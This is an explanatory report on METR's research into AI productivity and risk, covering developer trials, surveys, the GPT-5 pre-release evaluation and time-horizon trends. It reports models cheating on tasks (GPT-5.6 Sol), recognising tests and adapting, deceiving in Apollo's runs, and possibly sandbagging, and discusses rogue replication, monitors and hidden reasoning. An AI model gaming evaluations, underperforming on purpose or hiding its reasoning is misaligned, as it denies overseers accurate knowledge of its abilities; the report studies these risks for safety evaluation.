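- **Refusal to take part.** More developers than before said they would not do half their work without AI. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and saves the other half nothing, so that the true average is 20%. If half of the first group refuse to join, the average among those who remain falls to about 13%.
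- **Withheld tasks.** Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only applies to the tasks that developers submit.
- **Lower pay.** METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. This probably increased both refusals and withheld tasks, so METR can't attribute all of the change to better tools.
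- **Unfinished tasks.** Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks would look quicker than they should.
- **Parallel agents.** Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A developer who finishes two tasks in an hour, but logs an hour for each, has doubled their output without any apparent saving in time per task.

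METR thinks its figures understate the true speedup because the missing developers and tasks are those with the largest expected gains. It added that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. Other problems have an unclear effect on the figures. For example, some developers said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, including how many tests they wrote.

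*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the public data to estimate how much selection might matter. The overall speedup was 6%. It rose to 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and the developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. TFD then made assumptions that favoured a large speedup, namely that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. Under these assumptions, the speedup was about 20%. But this kind of adjustment cannot account for tasks unlike any in the sample, such as the 20-hour issues that AI could finish in two hours.

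METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. In a later progress report, METR made the stronger claim that the data suggested "material acceleration". The first wording fits the confidence intervals better. The developers' refusal to work without AI is evidence that they valued it, but doesn't establish that it sped them up, because participants in the first trial also liked AI while it was slowing them down.

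METR considered running shorter trials with higher pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. The last design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would give those who dislike working without AI even more reason to refuse to take part.

### What METR tried next

In the meantime, METR turned to cheaper methods. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers seven of METR's own technical staff, who used Claude Code in January 2026. Estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on tasks where they used the tool. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because finishing such tasks ten times faster does not mean producing ten times as much value.

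Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes low-priority work quick to do. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, though the project hardly needed it.

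A threefold speedup would mean 67% less time per task, far more than either group saved in the second trial. Selection in that trial may explain part of the difference, and overly optimistic answers may also contribute. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the increase.

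### From code written to software released

Other researchers have measured output instead of time, using records from much larger groups. Output can rise even if individual tasks take no less time, for example when a developer runs several agents at once. Measured output can also rise without much benefit. Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that developers in the first trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code on issues where they could use AI, even though those issues took them longer to finish.

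The study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the developers' company set a goal, through its chief technology officer, of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. This removes stable differences between people, which matters because early adopters were already much more productive.

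Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. METR's first trial would have missed the extra burden on reviewers, because it counted only the time spent by the developer who wrote the code.

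A pull request is only one step towards a product that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180% and the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

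Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified, single-stage version of their model shows why this matters:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (s − 1) / s

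Here Y is finished output, C is the amount of code, H is human effort at the next stage, and s is the elasticity. The equal weights are only for illustration. When s is 0.25, ρ is −3. If C and H both start at 1 and AI raises C to 10, Y rises to only about 1.26. Unlimited code would raise Y almost no further unless people did more of the remaining work or AI took over some of it.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. From mid-2025, more new apps appeared on three of four large marketplaces, but the number changed little on the fourth, SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones. The marketplace data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out software that companies build for themselves.

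## The GPT-5 evaluation and the dispute over its meaning

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, METR spent three weeks assessing whether the model could pose a catastrophic risk by acting on its own or by speeding up AI research. METR tested gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering. The findings appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model.

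METR assessed three risks:

- **AI R&D automation.** The model could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast.
- **Sabotage or strategic deception.** The model could undermine further AI development or mislead researchers about its abilities, for example by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could.
- **Rogue replication.** The model could obtain the resources to run and copy itself outside human control, and keep them despite attempts to shut it down.

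METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be capable of any of these. It added that its conclusions would probably still hold after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5.

### The argument from low capability

GPT-5's limited ability to work alone is evidence against all three risks. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval: 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only about 25 minutes.

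GPT-5 was nearing the top of METR's task suite, and a model that solves every fair task could be much more capable than its score suggests. METR therefore examined GPT-5's failures and found at least seven tasks that the model never solved and where METR was confident that the failures were not caused by faults in the tasks. A later check that left out some faulty tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, which is small compared with the confidence interval.

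METR explained why horizons of this size make a tenfold speedup unlikely in its November 2025 report on a successor model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If people still have to spend a share r of the original working time on checking and correcting AI output, then even an AI system that does everything else instantly gives:

maximum speedup = 1 / r

When r is 10%, the maximum speedup is tenfold. METR expected review and correction to take more than 10% in at least some areas, so a tenfold speedup would require nearly full automation of engineering. In the developer trial, reviewing and cleaning up AI output already took about 10% of the time a task would have needed without AI, even though AI did only part of the work.

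METR also cited the trial as evidence that practical benefits lag behind time horizons, so it treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what a model can do in practice.

OpenAI's own tests support the conclusion about AI research. In one, models had to use the original code and logs to find the causes of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested, at 2%.

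Rogue replication would require a model to work reliably while fraud investigators or the police tried to stop it. An 80% success rate is far too low for this. If each step of a ten-step plan has an 80% chance of success and the model can't recover from a mistake, the plan succeeds about 11% of the time. METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

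### Whether GPT-5 could have hidden its abilities

A low score is evidence of low ability only if the model was trying. In some of the tests, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer. An automated monitor based on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to METR's progress report, automated review did catch many cases of cheating, so the method could detect some misbehaviour, although a model that cheats openly is easier to catch than one that conceals its intentions.

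METR's staff also read some traces themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the type of evaluation. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, but in others it guessed the wrong evaluation or organisation.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw similar behaviour. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of Apollo's runs, compared with 8% for o3. But it showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it was deceptive. This is some evidence that it behaved better when it suspected a test, which makes the lower rate less reassuring.

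METR accepted that it had not taken rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could have faked its results. It thought current models were probably far from being able to do this consistently without detection. This reasoning is partly circular, because the best evidence that GPT-5 could not fake its results was its performance on the same tests. METR needed information from outside the tests that only OpenAI had.

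### What depended on OpenAI's answers

METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about how the company had trained the model and what it knew about the model's abilities. The table shows how the main answers supported METR's conclusions.

| OpenAI's answer | What it supported | What would fail if it were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and knew of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. | The time horizon as a fair measure of ability | The case against all three risks, since each conclusion assumes limited ability |
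| It had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. | The reasoning traces as evidence | The check for sandbagging, and with it some confidence in the time horizon |
| The measured abilities fitted the trend in effective training compute. | The assumption that the ability to deceive or sabotage had not suddenly jumped | The claim that GPT-5 could not have misled METR, and the margin of safety |
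| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. | Agreement with evidence that METR could not see | Potentially any of the conclusions, depending on the evidence |

GPT-5's time horizon was 50% longer than o3's, and METR's margin allows for another increase of the same proportion, to nearly three and a half hours. METR's conclusions would therefore stand if OpenAI had overlooked a tool that improved performance by 20%. A wrong answer from OpenAI about training pressure would be more serious, because a model that had learned to hide its reasoning could produce traces that looked normal.

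METR said that OpenAI's information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations, but it was relying on OpenAI's word. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR said it had not independently verified a similar list of statements and had assumed they were true. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve that report.

The evaluation's timing was another weakness. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have been before it received access. A company can use a model in its own research for months before release, and someone could steal the model during that time. The margin of safety partly addressed this by extending the conclusions to somewhat stronger models that OpenAI might already be developing. METR recommended assessing these risks with such a margin before or during training.

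### Plateau or trend

Many people had expected GPT-5 to be as large an advance as GPT-4 was in 2023. When it was not, some concluded that AI progress was slowing. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes François Fleuret of Meta, who saw "the plateau", and Gary Marcus, who saw "a point of diminishing returns". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the world might be in the "best case scenario for AI", with leading models performing similarly and predictions of mass job loss overhyped.

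Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". The newsletter Transformer added that the model was a poor test of whether larger models would bring further gains. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5, said that each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more computing power in initial training than the one before, but that GPT-5 had not. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published in Transformer a week later, attributed much of the disappointment to the model's name and expressed concern that the disappointment would give policymakers false comfort.

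Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a 50% horizon of eight hours by that point. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. This was still slow enough for Greenblatt to lower the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

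Greenblatt also suggested that the faster growth in 2025 might have been a single jump when o3 appeared. METR's figures are consistent with this. The horizon grew by half in the four months between o3 and GPT-5, which implies a doubling every six to seven months, close to the long-run rate. GPT-5 could still be above the long-run trend because o3 already was. Barnes and Greenblatt therefore agreed about the measurement. Barnes compared it with past progress and Greenblatt with a much faster scenario, and neither comparison supports a plateau.

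### Only fourteen tasks

All of these readings relied heavily on one graph. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, pointed out that the best models' horizons had stayed between one and four hours all year, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks.

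With so few tasks, solving one or two more can noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but failed all six lasting two to four hours, and these failures lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes. The topics were also public, and many were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises that AI companies had their own reasons to train on, so a company could inflate its score without intending to.

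The critique also argued that METR's S-shaped curve made an exponential trend almost inevitable. A METR employee replied that other curves gave the same trend, and attributed it to tasks being spread fairly evenly across doublings of length and models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. The suite's tasks span roughly 17 doublings of length, with an average of ten tasks per doubling, so solving another 6% of the suite should roughly double the horizon. As an example, one commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% overall, compared with 70% for GPT-5, and had a horizon about twice as long.

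METR introduced a revised suite in January 2026 and ran some of the same models on it, which provided a direct test. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480), and o3's rose from 94 to 121. On the new figures, the horizon was doubling every four and a half months between o3 and GPT-5, instead of every six to seven.

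The small sample is therefore a strong objection to conclusions about a single model or a few months of progress, but a weaker one to the long-run trend. The trend's doubling time stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023. The new suite has its own weakness, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks.

### Horizons after GPT-5

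Estimates for later models showed how a single result can mislead. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, only 18% longer than GPT-5's after more than three months, a gain small enough that it could suggest a plateau. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, though the confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 20.

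Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours after METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Greenblatt had expected a doubling time of about 170 days. At that rate, the best horizon would have grown from GPT-5's revised 214 minutes to about seven and a half hours by then. Progress on METR's tasks was faster than he expected and had not plateaued. He had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, and models reached it about half a year after that.

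In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR had also estimated the longest horizon that OpenAI's models might plausibly reach within six months. It resampled its data to get a range of growth rates and starting points, and allowed for OpenAI having had similar models about two months before release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for AI R&D automation or rogue replication.

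By the time METR could have checked this forecast, its measure was breaking down. In May 2026, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes. In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often that its horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating:

- 11.3 hours if it counted as failure
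- about 71 hours if METR left those runs out
- more than 270 hours if it counted as success

METR considered none of these figures robust. For comparison, counting cheating as success had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

Newsroom America reported that on the harder task suite Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, models continued to improve exponentially at work that a program can check but performed worse at work that requires judgement. Those who saw a plateau in 2025 were wrong about coding, but their scepticism has more support for tasks such as choosing a research direction.

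### From models to companies

METR said the GPT-5 evaluation had inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry. It began to favour periodic assessments of whole companies, including their unreleased models, over tests of a single model at release. Such assessments address the timing problem more directly than a margin of safety does. In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR concluded that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not hide a large operation from an active investigation.

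That month METR also criticised Anthropic's assessment of the risk from automated research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

From August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from an index that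 combines many benchmarks.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

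Anthropic's safety policy counts AI as having dramatically accelerated progress once the pace reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), reading the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. In a securities filing a few days before Cotra's post of 6 November, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

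None of this contradicts METR's conclusion about GPT-5. The twofold estimate concerns how fast models improve. The evaluation's threshold was a tenfold speedup in researchers' work, which would speed up model improvement by less than tenfold because experiments also need computing power. The acceleration also came after October 2025, and METR thought factors other than AI had probably influenced its early months.
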